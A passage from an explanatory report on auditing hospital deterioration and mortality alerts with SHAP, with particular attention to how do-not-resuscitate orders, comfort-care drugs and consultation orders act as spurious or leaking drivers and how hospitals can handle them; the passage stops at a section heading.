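The Hartford tool is also a good example of what an auditor will examine. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (Na, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues, 2023) describes how it predicts several outcomes for every inpatient each morning. One is "mortality", defined as dying in the hospital or leaving for hospice. The tool shows a red alert if this risk exceeds 20% or has risen by more than 10 percentage points since the day before. At the main hospital, 47.7% of red alerts were correct, and they caught 70.5% of the patients who died or went to hospice.

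Clicking on a prediction opens a waterfall plot, a bar chart that starts at the reference level and adds each input's SHAP value to reach the patient's score. Na and colleagues show the plot for a patient admitted on March 22, 2023, whose risk on March 24 was 0.238, compared with an average of 0.07. Age added 0.06, a high score on the nurses' fall-risk assessment added 0.05, and agitation added 0.02. Several consultation orders in the previous 24 hours also raised the risk, while the patient's average heart rate and red cell distribution width (a measure of how much red blood cells vary in size) lowered it.

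Agitation reflects the patient's condition, and a sudden change in it would be a good reason to send someone to the bedside. The consultation orders are more doubtful, because doctors call in specialists when a patient worries them, so the orders probably reflect a concern the team already had. The plot can't show whether the model uses them for that reason. A reviewer would have to open the chart, see who ordered the consultations and why, and check whether the alert added anything to what the team already knew.

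The patient went home with nursing services on March 28, so the alert was false by the tool's own definition. Na and colleagues present it as a success because the tool detected that the patient was getting worse, and the patient then recovered. Both descriptions are fair, and an auditor has to decide which one the sample will use. The definition of the outcome deserves the same attention. Going to hospice is partly a care decision, and DNR status is one of the model's inputs, so some of what the model learns is likely to be about decisions rather than illness.

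The plot also doesn't show why the patient's risk rose 22 points overnight, from 1.9% on March 23. Age is the largest contributor to the March 24 score, but the patient was only a day older, so age doesn't explain the rise. The plot shows why this patient's risk was higher than the average patient's, but a doctor who sees an alert wants to know what changed.

### Explaining the rise as well as the level

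Doctors at Hartford told the developers that learning a young patient's risk had jumped was more useful than learning an 80-year-old's was still high, which they usually knew. *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues, 2019) bases its method on changes in risk. A clinician who returns to a patient may face dozens or hundreds of new entries in the record, and an explanation should pick out the few that account for the change in risk since the last visit.

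Hardt and colleagues used integrated gradients, a relative of SHAP for neural networks. It moves the inputs gradually from a baseline to their actual values and adds up how strongly the score responds along the way. The baseline is usually all zeros, but they used the patient's most recent results from before the last review. If a patient's temperature was 98°F at the doctor's last review and is 102°F now, the path between the two crosses the fever threshold, and temperature gets credit for the effect on the score. A method that looked only at small changes around 102°F might give it almost none.

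To test this, they used records from intensive care patients in Boston and generated alerts when the predicted risk of death had risen by at least half, to 20% or more, since a review 12 hours after admission. An intensive care doctor and two medical students went through 40 alerts and judged whether the results selected by each method showed that the patient had got worse. They accepted 57% of the top three results from the new method, 52% from a simple statistical method, 33% from a method that uses a neural network's attention weights, and 24% of results chosen at random. With only 40 alerts, the difference between the first two is too small to show which is better. In one patient with presumed sepsis, the new method picked a diastolic blood pressure of 55, which would not be alarming on its own but was a drop from 72, where it had been for hours.

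These figures show that clinicians found the selected results convincing, but not whether those results raised the alert. One model generated the alerts and others supplied the explanations, so the explanations may not be faithful to the alerts, as Hardt and colleagues acknowledge. They leave open whether the method helps anyone identify false alerts. They also allowed only vital signs and selected laboratory tests to appear as explanations. They left out drugs because a drug such as norepinephrine, which doctors give to patients in shock, accompanies a high risk of death without causing it. Leaving drugs out is sensible at the bedside, but an auditor is looking for those drivers and should not filter the list of explanations.

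Their baseline also keeps the record of which tests staff ran and when, and replaces only the results, which an auditor needs to change. If the model reacted to a doctor's order for a lactate test, the order would be in both the baseline and the current data and would get no credit. An audit baseline should be the record as it stood at the last review, without the later orders.

SHAP can do this with a background of one row, containing the patient's own inputs at the last review. The SHAP values then add up to the rise in the score:

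$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x_{\text{now}}) - f(x_{\text{then}})$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_{\text{now}}$ is the set of inputs when the alert fired, and $x_{\text{then}}$ is the set at the last review. With interventional SHAP, an input that hasn't changed gets a value of exactly 0.

In the earlier model, a patient with both a DNR order and a raised lactate scores 1. Suppose one patient has had the order for a week and their lactate rose today, while another has had a raised lactate since yesterday and signed the order this morning.

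| | Level, compared with all patients | Rise, if only the lactate is new | Rise, if only the DNR order is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNR order | 2.34 | 0 | 3 |
| Raised lactate | 1.24 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 3.58 | 2 | 3 |

The two patients have the same inputs, score and waterfall plot, but one alert fired because the patient got sicker and the other because somebody completed a form. Only the attribution of the rise in score distinguishes the two alerts.

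Subtracting yesterday's SHAP values from today's can give a misleading explanation of why the risk score changed. For the first patient, it would attribute 0.45 of the rise to a DNR order that had not changed, because the order and the lactate interact in this model.

The report should give SHAP values for the score's level as well as for its rise. If the alert threshold were 0, the first patient's lactate would have set off the alert only because the old DNR order had already raised the score. Without the order, the same lactate would have produced a score of −2. An auditor who looked only at the rise would miss the order's contribution. Inputs that change simply because time passes, such as hours since admission, will account for a small part of every rise and are best listed separately.

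### Comparing groups of alerts

Once every alert has SHAP values, the next step is to look for what the false alerts have in common. No published audit appears to have traced erroneous hospital alerts to both DNR orders and medications. The closest work is *Learning from failure*, a short report by Li, Huang and colleagues (2022) on a software tool. They trained a model on emergency patients with sepsis-related diagnoses to predict admission to intensive care. In a test set of 2,307 patients, the model made 262 errors (119 false positives and 143 false negatives). For each error, their tool picks out the inputs whose SHAP values pushed the prediction in the wrong direction, then ranks them across all the errors.

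Among the false positives, the top contributors were a blood gas test on admission (55 patients), missing ethnicity (88 patients) and low systolic blood pressure (17 patients, averaging 82). Among the false negatives, the top contributors were a long-term prescription for a hormonal condition (67 patients), no blood gas test (52 patients) and normal blood pressure (129 patients). Several of these look like the suspect drivers described earlier. Doctors order a blood gas test for patients who seem seriously ill, and a blank ethnicity field presumably reflects how the patient was admitted.

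However, the tool treats any input that pushed towards a wrong answer as a source of error. In one false positive, the patient had a systolic pressure of 82 but didn't go to intensive care. That pressure is dangerously low, and a model that ignored it would be worse. The counts also lack a comparison with true positives. A blood gas test contributed to 46% of the false positives, but it may well have contributed to a higher share of the true positives.

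Zamanzadeh, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Data-driven prediction of continuous renal replacement therapy survival*, built a model to predict which severely ill patients would survive a slow form of dialysis. They ranked the inputs by SHAP value separately for true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. The top ten inputs in each group largely overlapped with the top ten for all patients, so the rankings showed what the model relied on but did little to explain why it was sometimes wrong.

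Stenwig, Salvi and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of correctly and incorrectly classified patients for in-hospital mortality prediction*, help to explain this. They trained three kinds of model to predict death among intensive care patients, repeated the process 100 times with different splits of the data, and kept the patients on whom at least 90% of the predictions agreed. About 11% of all patients were consistent false positives, and 7% were consistent true positives. No single input distinguished the two groups. Misclassified patients resembled others with the same prediction more than those with the same outcome, so survivors predicted to die looked like patients who did die.

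This is expected, since a model gives two patients similar scores because their inputs are similar. But it means that a driver common to all alerts won't stand out among the false ones. Suppose that a DNR order is the largest contributor to 30% of false alerts and 30% of true ones. The comparison would show no difference, even though the order is the largest contributor to 30% of all the ward's alerts. The comparison can even make the order look like one of the model's better inputs. In a model that predicts death, the order will probably be more common among the true alerts, because patients with DNR orders die more often.

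An auditor therefore needs more than one comparison. Comparing all alerts with patients who had none shows which inputs drive the model's predictions, and the auditor must then judge whether each one suits the alert's purpose. Comparing false alerts with true ones shows which inputs reduce precision. For missed events, it is useful to list the inputs with the most negative SHAP values.

The false and true alerts being compared should also have similar scores. If true alerts have higher scores on average, most inputs that raise risk will have larger SHAP values among them. That difference comes from the scores and doesn't help explain the errors. Comparing the two groups within narrow score bands avoids most of this problem.

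Averages can also hide small groups of alerts with different causes. Some false sepsis alerts have a purely medical cause, such as chronic kidney disease that produces the same abnormal results as an organ failing from infection. Others may come from an antibiotic order given before routine surgery. To separate such groups, it helps to split the alerts by ward, long-term diagnosis and time since admission. Zamanzadeh and colleagues also fitted a decision tree to the model's errors to find combinations of inputs that separate wrong predictions from right ones. The tree picked out different conditions, laboratory results and medications from those in the SHAP rankings. Such a tree can suggest which charts to read, but it will find patterns in noise if there are few errors.

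Comparing hospitals can also help. At Hartford, the patient's current department was a leading input at the largest hospital but did not make the top 30 at the smallest, which has no intensive care unit. Doctors thought the smallest hospital's narrower range of departments explained the difference. A difference that nobody could explain would be a good reason to examine how each hospital records the input.

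### Reading cases against the chart

The comparisons identify features that may be spurious drivers, and clinicians have to decide which ones are. It seems best for reviewers to first read the chart up to the moment of the alert and write down whether the patient needed attention and why. They should see the SHAP values only afterwards, because the list of drivers would shape what they notice in the chart. While reading the chart, they also should not know whether the patient later had the event, because it is easy to find warning signs in the record of somebody who died.

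Reviewers then examine each main driver. They check whether the recorded value matches what happened at the bedside, to find data-entry artefacts, and when it entered the record, to find leakage. They also ask whether the people who received the alert already knew about the driver, and whether it is a reason to take the action the alert is meant to prompt. They then mark the driver as sound or assign it to one of the four suspect kinds from the first section. Two reviewers working separately will disagree about some drivers, and the report should state how often.

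A ventilator setting shows why the chart is necessary. Hardt and colleagues found that a tidal volume (the amount of air in each breath) of 500 ml was associated with a high risk of death, although 500 ml is normal. This was partly because staff recorded tidal volume only for patients on ventilators, but the association remained when the researchers compared those patients with each other. Doctors can set a ventilator to deliver a fixed volume, commonly 500 ml, or a fixed pressure, which lets the volume vary. They choose fixed volume more often for the sickest patients, so the 500 ml reading reflected that choice. Nobody could have worked this out from a SHAP value alone.

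Last, the auditor counts how many alerts in each sample each driver contributed to, and in how many it was among the largest contributors. It is more useful to count the alerts in which the driver's SHAP value exceeded the margin by which the score passed the threshold. If a score passed by 0.5 and a medication order contributed 1.2, the alert might not have fired without the order. This is only a rough screen, since a SHAP value isn't the amount by which the score would fall, but it helps to decide which drivers to test properly. The counts should stay separate for each sample, because pooling 60 false alerts with 60 true ones wouldn't reflect the mix of alerts on a real ward.

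#### The weekly reviews at Hartford

Na and colleagues describe this kind of review in practice. From the second half of 2021, four lead physicians tried the tool in five units of the main hospital. Every week they reviewed patients and their predictions and left a written comment on each one, and the technical team met them to discuss changes. If the model gave a patient a high chance of going home but the patient wasn't ready, the physician noted what was in the way and the team looked for a way to include it. The reviews also led the team to extract every daily measurement of agitation instead of only the latest, so that the model could detect changes.

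The reviews were meant to improve the predictions and win the doctors' trust, not to search for spurious drivers, and the paper gives no count of how many they found. The published example concerns discharges. The routine would still suit an audit well, because the comments came within days from people who knew the patients.

SHAP plots showed that the mortality model relied heavily on red cell distribution width, which the doctors hadn't been using. The team found several papers linking it to mortality, and the doctors agreed to consider it in their own assessments. Na and colleagues offer this as an example of clinicians learning from a model. It may be one, but auditors should be a little uneasy about it. Hardt and colleagues barred the same measurement from their explanations because predictive models often pick it up but its meaning is poorly understood. Almost any input that predicts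 death will have some paper to support it, so a plausible citation isn't enough to justify relying on it. Reviewers should go back to asking whether the input gives the person receiving the alert a reason to act.

### Using staff responses to find unhelpful alerts

An alert that tells staff nothing new may still be accurate, so outcome data won't identify it, but records of how staff responded might. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, tried this approach at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The alerts were rule-based reminders, such as prompts to order a flu vaccine, and did not use risk scores. Over two years, 139 kinds of alert fired 2,991,823 times, and staff accepted 12.3% of them.

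The researchers trained a model to predict whether a clinician would accept each alert, using 2,689 facts about the patient, the clinician and the setting. They explained the model with three methods that extract if-then rules, rather than with SHAP, because a rule can go straight into the alert's settings. For example, if the model learned that clinicians hardly ever accept breast cancer screening reminders for hospice patients, the suggestion would be to stop showing the reminders for them.

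The process produced 1,727 suggestions. Of these, 76 fully or partly matched changes the hospital had already made by hand, and staff identified another 20 as helpful in interviews. Together, the 96 suggestions would have removed 278,807 alerts, or 9.3% of the total. More than nine-tenths of that reduction came from two alerts, one about marking a patient as having arrived in a bed and one about incomplete medication lists. The hospital had already run a large campaign to clean up its alerts, so a hospital that has reviewed its alerts less might find more.

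The suggestions that clinicians rejected show that staff may dismiss an alert because it is bad, but may also have learned to ignore a good one. One suggestion was to stop showing an alert about suicidal patients to a behavioural health department whose staff seldom accepted it. Clinicians replied that the department had no bearing on whether the alert was appropriate, and that its staff might need retraining. Another was to drop a reminder to offer naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, when a patient was only renewing a prescription. The hospital kept the reminder because Tennessee law strongly encourages the drug's use.

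The same process could work for risk alerts, with SHAP or extracted rules showing which inputs are associated with rejected alerts. In *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues (2026) give reasons to be careful about treating doctors' responses as correct. Their health system uses a model to flag patients at high risk of death so that doctors will discuss goals of care. Hospital doctors responded to 1,830 of these alerts and disagreed with 15.7%, more often when the patient was younger or less severely ill. Among these patients, doctors' agreement predicted death within 30 days about as well as raising the alert threshold from 25% to 50%, but neither did much better than chance (AUROCs of about 0.55 to 0.57).

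Doctors who agreed were much more likely to record a conversation about goals of care, refer the patient to palliative care or change the resuscitation order. This can mislead an auditor if the model takes DNR orders as an input, because an early alert may lead to an order, which then raises the next score. A chart review should note whether the order came before or after the first alert.

### Whether SHAP helps the reviewers

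All of this assumes that people can use SHAP values to spot a bad alert. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested that assumption with 159 participants, mostly students. In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether a model was right to classify people as earning more than $50,000 a year. They were correct 59% of the time without SHAP values and 61% with them. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers could rule out one larger than five percentage points. The second experiment, on predictions of school grades with 13 inputs instead of five, found no significant benefit either.

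SHAP did change what people paid attention to. In one case from the second experiment, 11 of 29 participants who saw a large SHAP value for a student's absences mentioned the absences, compared with 2 of 20 who saw no SHAP values. In the first experiment, participants sometimes discounted the model's confidence when the explanation seemed to make no sense. SHAP can therefore draw a reviewer's attention to a neglected input, which is most of what an auditor needs. Weerts and colleagues asked people to guess whether a prediction was correct, so their results are less informative about an auditor's task of judging whether the reasons for a prediction are acceptable. They are still a good argument against using SHAP to sort true alerts from false ones at the bedside.

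The results of a randomised trial are more worrying. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave written cases of acute respiratory failure to 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. A standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it came with explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

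The explanations in this trial were images, not SHAP values, and each clinician saw only a few cases with the biased model. Someone who reads 60 alerts in a row and keeps finding the same medication order at the top has a better chance of noticing the problem. Still, the result suggests that a hospital can't rely on clinicians to spot a faulty model from explanations shown during ordinary work. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a research review, reports a similar pattern among 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, not a significant further gain.

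Interviews suggest why bedside staff may not question a bad explanation. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia. They showed participants alerts that had correctly predicted a patient's decline, each with two explanations that named different factors or ranked them differently. The disagreement didn't bother most participants. They cared more about accurate predictions than accurate explanations, and one senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". That attitude is reasonable for a nurse with a patient to check on, but it means that an accurate alert with a spurious driver could go unreported for years. Every alert in the study was correct, so we don't know how the same people would treat a strange explanation for a false one.

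The participants wanted to see trends in vital signs, and found routine facts such as length of stay much less useful. This fits the case for explaining the rise in risk. However, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, the protocol for a new trial of cardiac arrest alerts, argues that SHAP values don't lead to clinical action. The trial is designed to measure how quickly staff intervene after an alert instead. That is a fair criticism of showing SHAP values to busy doctors, but an auditor doesn't use them to make treatment decisions.

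Reviewers may also approve of a SHAP explanation because it agrees with them, and so accept a driver that merely sounds medical, such as an antibiotic order in a sepsis alert. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff, many participants praised SHAP plots and felt they matched their clinical experience. One was pleased that the top factor was the one they would have guessed, and another admitted to not knowing what a SHAP value was. Reviewers need a short introduction to what the values mean, including that an absent DNR order can have a SHAP value too.

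A hospital can test its own reviewers before relying on them. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the contributions in ten explanations so that they no longer matched their inputs, then gave them to doctors without warning. An auditor could likewise mix a few scrambled lists in with the real charts and exclude them from the count. If reviewers accept the scrambled lists about as often as the real ones, their approval of a driver isn't evidence that it is sound.

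## Do-not-resuscitate orders and other end-of-life records

Hospitals record end-of-life decisions in several places, and a risk model may draw on any of them. The most direct record is the patient's code status, which tells staff what to do if the heart or breathing stops. "Full code" means staff should attempt resuscitation, and "partial code" means the patient accepts only some of the procedures. The other entries are a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order and "comfort care only". All of these entries are easy to spot in a list of SHAP values, but deciding whether they belong there is harder because their meaning depends on when staff made the entry and what the model predicts.

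### When the orders enter the record

According to *Prospective evaluation of social risks, physical function, and cognitive function*, staff at Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in northern California can't admit a patient without choosing a code status, though they can change it later. In a hospital without this rule, a blank field may mean that the patient wants resuscitation or that nobody has asked.

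Walkey, Weinberg and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Do-Not-Resuscitate Orders and Hospital Mortality Rate Among Patients With Pneumonia*, explain that do-not-resuscitate orders from the first 24 hours mostly reflect long-term illness and wishes the patient already had, while later ones generally mean that treatment isn't working. In *Do-not-resuscitate orders in patients with community-acquired pneumonia*, doctors wrote the late orders after a median of six days, and the median time from then to death was four days. *Current End-of-Life Care Needs and Care Practices in Acute Care Hospitals* reports that 87.5% of 1,018 patients who died had an order, written a median of seven days before death.

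Some orders follow the event that an alert is supposed to predict. Among 200 patients who died in intensive care, *Timing is everything* found 34 (17%) whose DNR order came after a cardiac arrest and an attempt at resuscitation. If a model of cardiac arrest has a single yes-or-no DNR input for the whole stay, it will learn from orders that resulted from the arrest, a problem called label leakage.

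Patients also change their minds. In the usual-care group of a trial described in *Does Checklist-Guided Shared Decision Making Have a Sustained Effect on Code Status*, 7.3% of medical inpatients switched from full code to DNR during follow-up and 5.1% switched the other way. An input that records whether a patient has ever had an order will be wrong about the current status of the second group.

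Palliative care consultations often come before a DNR order. In a study of children, *Timing of Do-Not-Resuscitate Order Establishment Varies by Illness Trajectory and Clinical Context*, 95 of the 115 patients with a DNR order received it on or after their first palliative consultation, and only six received it earlier. Adults may differ, but a model with both inputs could easily count one decision twice. An auditor at Hartford should also check which specialists the "consultation orders" refer to, because the tool there counts discharge to hospice as death and a palliative referral may be a step towards hospice.

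Research datasets often have only a billing code for a do-not-resuscitate order (Z66 in the current international classification). *Validity of ICD codes to identify do-not-resuscitate orders among older adults* (Callahan, Acharya and Hollenbeak, 2023) compared billing codes with the medical records of 5,016 heart failure patients. The codes identified 1,268 of the 1,498 patients with an order in their record and wrongly marked another 120 as having one. The codes are fairly accurate, but alone they don't show when the doctor wrote the order. US insurance claims have a separate flag for whether it was present on admission. *Association of Do-Not-Resuscitate Patient Case Mix With Publicly Reported Risk-Standardized Hospital Mortality* (Pollock, Herrin and colleagues, 2020) used this flag on 4.9 million stays covered by Medicare, the US public insurer for older people. Patients had an order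 on admission in 16.2% of stays and at some point in 19.4%, so about one order in six came later. A model that doesn't use the flag can't distinguish these later orders from those present on admission.

### The drugs and missing tests that come with comfort care

A switch to comfort care changes many inputs at once. Warmels, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Adherence with Best Practices in End-of-Life Care*, describe a form that doctors at an Ottawa hospital use to make the switch. The patient must have a DNR order and be within hours or days of death, and the doctor must have discussed the goals of care with the patient or a substitute. The form then prompts the doctor to prescribe several drugs:

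- opioids
- haloperidol or a similar antipsychotic
- midazolam, a sedative, and lorazepam for seizures
- anticholinergics, which reduce secretions in the airway

The form also prompts the doctor to stop treatments that no longer help, such as intravenous fluids. In the year the researchers studied after the form was introduced, 84% of patients whom staff expected to die were prescribed an antipsychotic, 86% a benzodiazepine (the class that includes midazolam and lorazepam) and 87% an anticholinergic. Only 12% had blood tests in their last 24 hours. A model could therefore detect comfort care from new prescriptions for these drugs or from the absence of new test results, even if its data didn't include code status.

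Comfort care drugs don't necessarily reflect symptoms. In *The meaning of comfort measures only order sets*, an interview study, a palliative care specialist recalls a nurse practitioner asking to start a morphine infusion because a patient was "comfort care now", although the woman was happily watching television. In a model, that infusion would be a proxy only for her comfort care status.

Most of these drugs have other uses, and surgical patients receive opioids every day, so the combination and the route are more informative than any single drug. *Medication use during end-of-life care in a palliative care centre* found that doctors at a Dutch centre prescribed morphine, midazolam and haloperidol most often on the day of death. Almost 90% of patients took medication by mouth on admission, but by the day of death more than 90% received it under the skin. The next section covers drugs that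 reflect a suspected diagnosis, such as antibiotics.

### Why an order can raise one score and lower another

A DNR order usually raises a predicted risk of death. In the pneumonia study that timed the late orders, 62% of patients with an order died within 30 days, compared with 4% of those without one. The relative difference was largest among patients who looked least ill. After adjustment, the hazard of death was about 32 times as high with an order for patients who scored 0 or 1 on CURB-65, a pneumonia severity score from 0 to 5, but about 9 times as high for those who scored 3 to 5. The first figure is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 123. A model that learns this pattern will give the order its largest SHAP values in patients whose other measurements suggest low risk, and those alerts will puzzle a rescue team most.

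The effect can reverse if the model predicts a treatment, because staff may withhold that treatment from patients with a DNR order. *Differences in Characteristics, Hospital Care and Outcomes* covers 1,064 critically ill patients in Taipei, all of whom had a DNR order at some point. Staff intubated 15.6% of those who signed the order within 24 hours of arrival and 39.9% of those who signed later. A model trained to predict intubation in this group would probably assign a lower risk to patients with an early order, even though an early order is not evidence of healthier lungs. No published SHAP plot appears to show a DNR order lowering the predicted risk of transfer to intensive care, so this reversal is an inference from treatment rates.

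Pollock and colleagues found a similar reversal between hospitals. Among heart failure patients, the fifth of hospitals with the most DNR patients had a higher 30-day death rate than the fifth with the fewest (11.7% against 10.7%) but a lower readmission rate (20.7% against 22.1%).

Models that combine several events into one outcome, as the Epic Deterioration Index does, are harder to audit. Suppose that over the next day 4% of DNR patients on a ward die and 1% go to intensive care, while 1% of otherwise similar patients die and 4% go to intensive care. The combined risk is 5% in both groups, so the DNR order doesn't help the model predict the outcome and its SHAP value will be close to zero. An auditor might conclude that code status doesn't matter on this ward, even though it affects which event is more likely.

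### How much the orders add to predictions of death

The most direct evidence comes from Alkam, Tarshizi and Van Benschoten (2026), in *Risk Stratification for In-Hospital Mortality in Alzheimer’s Disease Using Interpretable Regression*. They used records of 88,875 US hospital stays by people with Alzheimer's disease, 4.7% of which ended in death. They trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model on diagnoses, demographic details, DNR status and receipt of palliative care. In the XGBoost model, palliative care, acute respiratory failure, DNR status, sepsis, acute kidney injury and age had the largest mean absolute SHAP values.

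With both end-of-life inputs, XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.887 and logistic regression 0.879. Without them, these fell to 0.811 and 0.806. The area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average positive predictive value across all thresholds, fell by more than a third for XGBoost, from 0.324 to 0.206. After the inputs were removed, respiratory failure, sepsis, age and kidney injury ranked highest by SHAP.

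A high place in the ranking does not mean that an input has a large effect on each patient. Suppose a yes-or-no input to a logistic regression has weight $w$ and a share $p$ of patients have it. Its interventional SHAP value is $w(1-p)$ in those patients, and its average size over all patients is

$$2\,w\,p\,(1-p)$$

This is largest when half the patients have it. The table applies both formulas to the study's odds ratios, using their natural logarithms as the weights.

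| Input | Odds ratio for death | Share of patients | SHAP value in a patient who has it | Average size over all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palliative care | 6.19 | 11.3% | 1.62 | 0.37 |
| Acute respiratory failure | 5.15 | 14.2% | 1.41 | 0.40 |
| Sepsis | 2.26 | 15.7% | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| DNR order | 2.20 | 32.1% | 0.54 | 0.34 |

The DNR order ranks above sepsis overall because twice as many patients have one, but sepsis would contribute more to a single alert. By these odds ratios, a patient with both end-of-life inputs has 13.6 times the odds of death of an otherwise identical patient with neither. A predicted risk of 2% would become about 22%, enough to pass a 20% threshold like Hartford's with no change in the patient's condition.

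Alkam and colleagues recommend keeping both models. The restricted one would run early in the stay to prompt closer monitoring, and the full one would support later discussions about goals of care. The division makes sense, but the data can't show that either model would work at those times. The dataset has one record per stay, so a palliative care code from the last day looks the same as one from the first. The restricted model's lower AUROC also doesn't mean it would produce worse rescue alerts, because part of the full model's advantage came from identifying patients whose deaths staff already expected.

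An older study, *Influence of resuscitation status on the performance of APACHE III, APACHE IV* (Keegan, Gajic and Afessa, 2011), found much smaller gains from adding DNR status to three scores that estimate the risk of death in intensive care. Among 2,596 patients, the AUROC rose from 0.868 to 0.876 for APACHE III, from 0.861 to 0.868 for APACHE IV, and from 0.801 to 0.816 for SAPS III. None of these increases was statistically significant.

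Timing probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Keegan and colleagues counted only orders in place by the end of the first day in intensive care, when 32.5% of the patients who later died had one. Their scores also included detailed physiological measurements, which the Alzheimer's data lacked, so the order could add less information. But a small gain in AUROC doesn't guarantee a small SHAP value. If an order and a set of blood results carry overlapping information, a model can rely heavily on the order and still rank patients about as well as it did without it.

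#### An order does not mean that death is near

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Real-Time Early Warning System for Monitoring Inpatient Mortality Risk*, tested a model on 11,762 stays at two hospitals and sorted patients into three risk groups. They report deaths among patients with DNR orders, so the figures for patients without them can be calculated by subtracting these deaths from the totals.

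| Risk group | Died, with a DNR order | Died, without one |
|---|---|---|
| High | 57 of 76 (75%) | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Intermediate | 68 of 168 (40.5%) | 15 of 159 (9.4%) |
| Low | 88 of 1,537 (5.73%) | 16 of 9,799 (0.16%) |

Most patients with an order were in the low-risk group, and about 94% of those survived their stay, so it would be wrong to treat an order as a sign of imminent death. The right-hand column shows that within each risk group, patients with an order still died more often than patients without one. Some patients may have received the order after the model scored them, which would exaggerate this difference.

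Hospitals also differ in how often they write orders and in how many patients with orders die. In the 303 California hospitals that Walkey and colleagues studied, the share of pneumonia patients with an early order was 8.9% at the 25th percentile and 22.3% at the 75th. Among patients with orders, 22.9% died in the quarter of hospitals that used them most, compared with 36.1% in the quarter that used them least. *Practice and Predictors of Do-Not-Resuscitate Orders in a Tertiary-Care Intensive Care Unit* reports a still higher figure from a Saudi unit, where 82.4% of patients with an order died in hospital. A model trained in one of these places would give an order the wrong weight in another.

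### What a hospital can do about the orders

#### Build the alert around full-code patients

Escobar (2020) describes Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor, which runs in 21 hospitals. It predicts unplanned transfer to intensive care, or death on the ward, among patients who are full code. These outcomes are close to what a rescue team might prevent. Code status is also an input, so if the deaths of DNR patients don't count as events in the training data, the model should learn to associate a DNR order with lower risk.

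The system still scores patients with partial-code and DNR orders, and excludes only those in intensive care or receiving comfort care alone. Specially trained nurses at a remote site read the chart before anyone on the ward hears about the alert. The patient's physician can then start a rescue, request an urgent palliative consultation, or do both. In a comparison covering 19 of the hospitals, adjusted mortality within 30 days of an alert was 16% lower where the system was running, and fewer patients died without a palliative care referral. The study can't separate the effect of the model from the effects of the nurses and the new routines. It shows that a hospital can define the outcome by code status without denying DNR patients an alert, provided someone reads the chart first, which many hospitals may not be able to afford.

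#### Exclude patients with end-of-life orders

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that estimates risk from patterns in what nurses record. The trial took the stricter approach of excluding hospice and palliative care patients, and anyone whose DNR, do-not-intubate or comfort care order came before the first outcome event. Among the remaining 60,893 stays, the risk of death was 35.6% lower on units where clinicians saw the scores, while unplanned transfers to intensive care were 24.9% more likely.

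The case for this rule is that a trial of a rescue alert should count deaths that a rescue could prevent. But an alert can influence who gets excluded. If a high score prompts a conversation and the patient then signs a DNR order, the analysis excludes that patient and doesn't count a later death. Saleska and colleagues found that doctors who agreed with a mortality alert were more likely to change the resuscitation order, so this could have happened in this trial too. It is unclear how much it contributed to the result. The trial also can't show whether the alerts help or harm patients with DNR orders.

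Some studies also exclude patients because of later events. Smit, Krijthe and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an early warning model for hospitalized COVID-19 patients*, removed everyone who received end-of-life care or an order against intensive care at any point in the stay. A live system can't do this because it scores patients before all of these decisions have been made. Of the 3,514 remaining stays, 539 led to intensive care and only two ended in an unexpected death, so the model almost entirely predicts admission to intensive care. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* used a fairer rule and discarded only the events that happened after a comfort care order.

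#### Drop the input

Removing code status from the model stops a signed DNR order from triggering an alert. It also removes a source of unfairness, since early DNR orders vary with social factors as well as medical ones. In the quarter of California hospitals with the most early orders, 73% of patients were white, compared with 45% in the quarter with the fewest, though patients in both groups had about the same number of long-term illnesses.

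However, deleting a column leaves the outcome unchanged. If expected deaths still count as events, the model can learn to predict them from palliative consultations, morphine or missing blood tests instead. It will also keep alerting for patients receiving comfort care unless a separate rule stops it. Deleting the column works best when the hospital also removes deaths under comfort care from the outcome and checks the model for these substitutes.

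#### Keep it for a different purpose

Some analyses, such as comparisons of hospital death rates, should account for DNR orders, because otherwise a hospital can look dangerous for respecting its patients' wishes. When Walkey and colleagues compared hospitals' pneumonia death rates without adjusting for DNR status, 27 hospitals stood out for unusually high mortality. Only 14 of them still did after adjustment.

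Hospitals could also keep the DNR order as an input to an alert that prompts a conversation about goals of care. Ye and colleagues suggest that an alert should summon a rapid response team for a patient without a DNR order, and help staff prepare the family if the patient has one. But a DNR order usually means that at least part of the conversation has already happened, so an alert driven by one may be accurate and still unhelpful. The order is a more useful input if the alert is meant to offer more support to patients who have already decided.

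The evidence for such alerts is also mixed. *A Machine Learning-Based Clinical Decision Support System to Improve End-of-Life Care* reports on one at the University of Missouri. Documentation of advance directives had been declining steeply and improved immediately after the launch, but palliative consultations and resuscitation orders did not improve. The model also separated patients much less well than in development, and the hospital withdrew it after 16 months.

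### Whether exclusion denies patients a rescue

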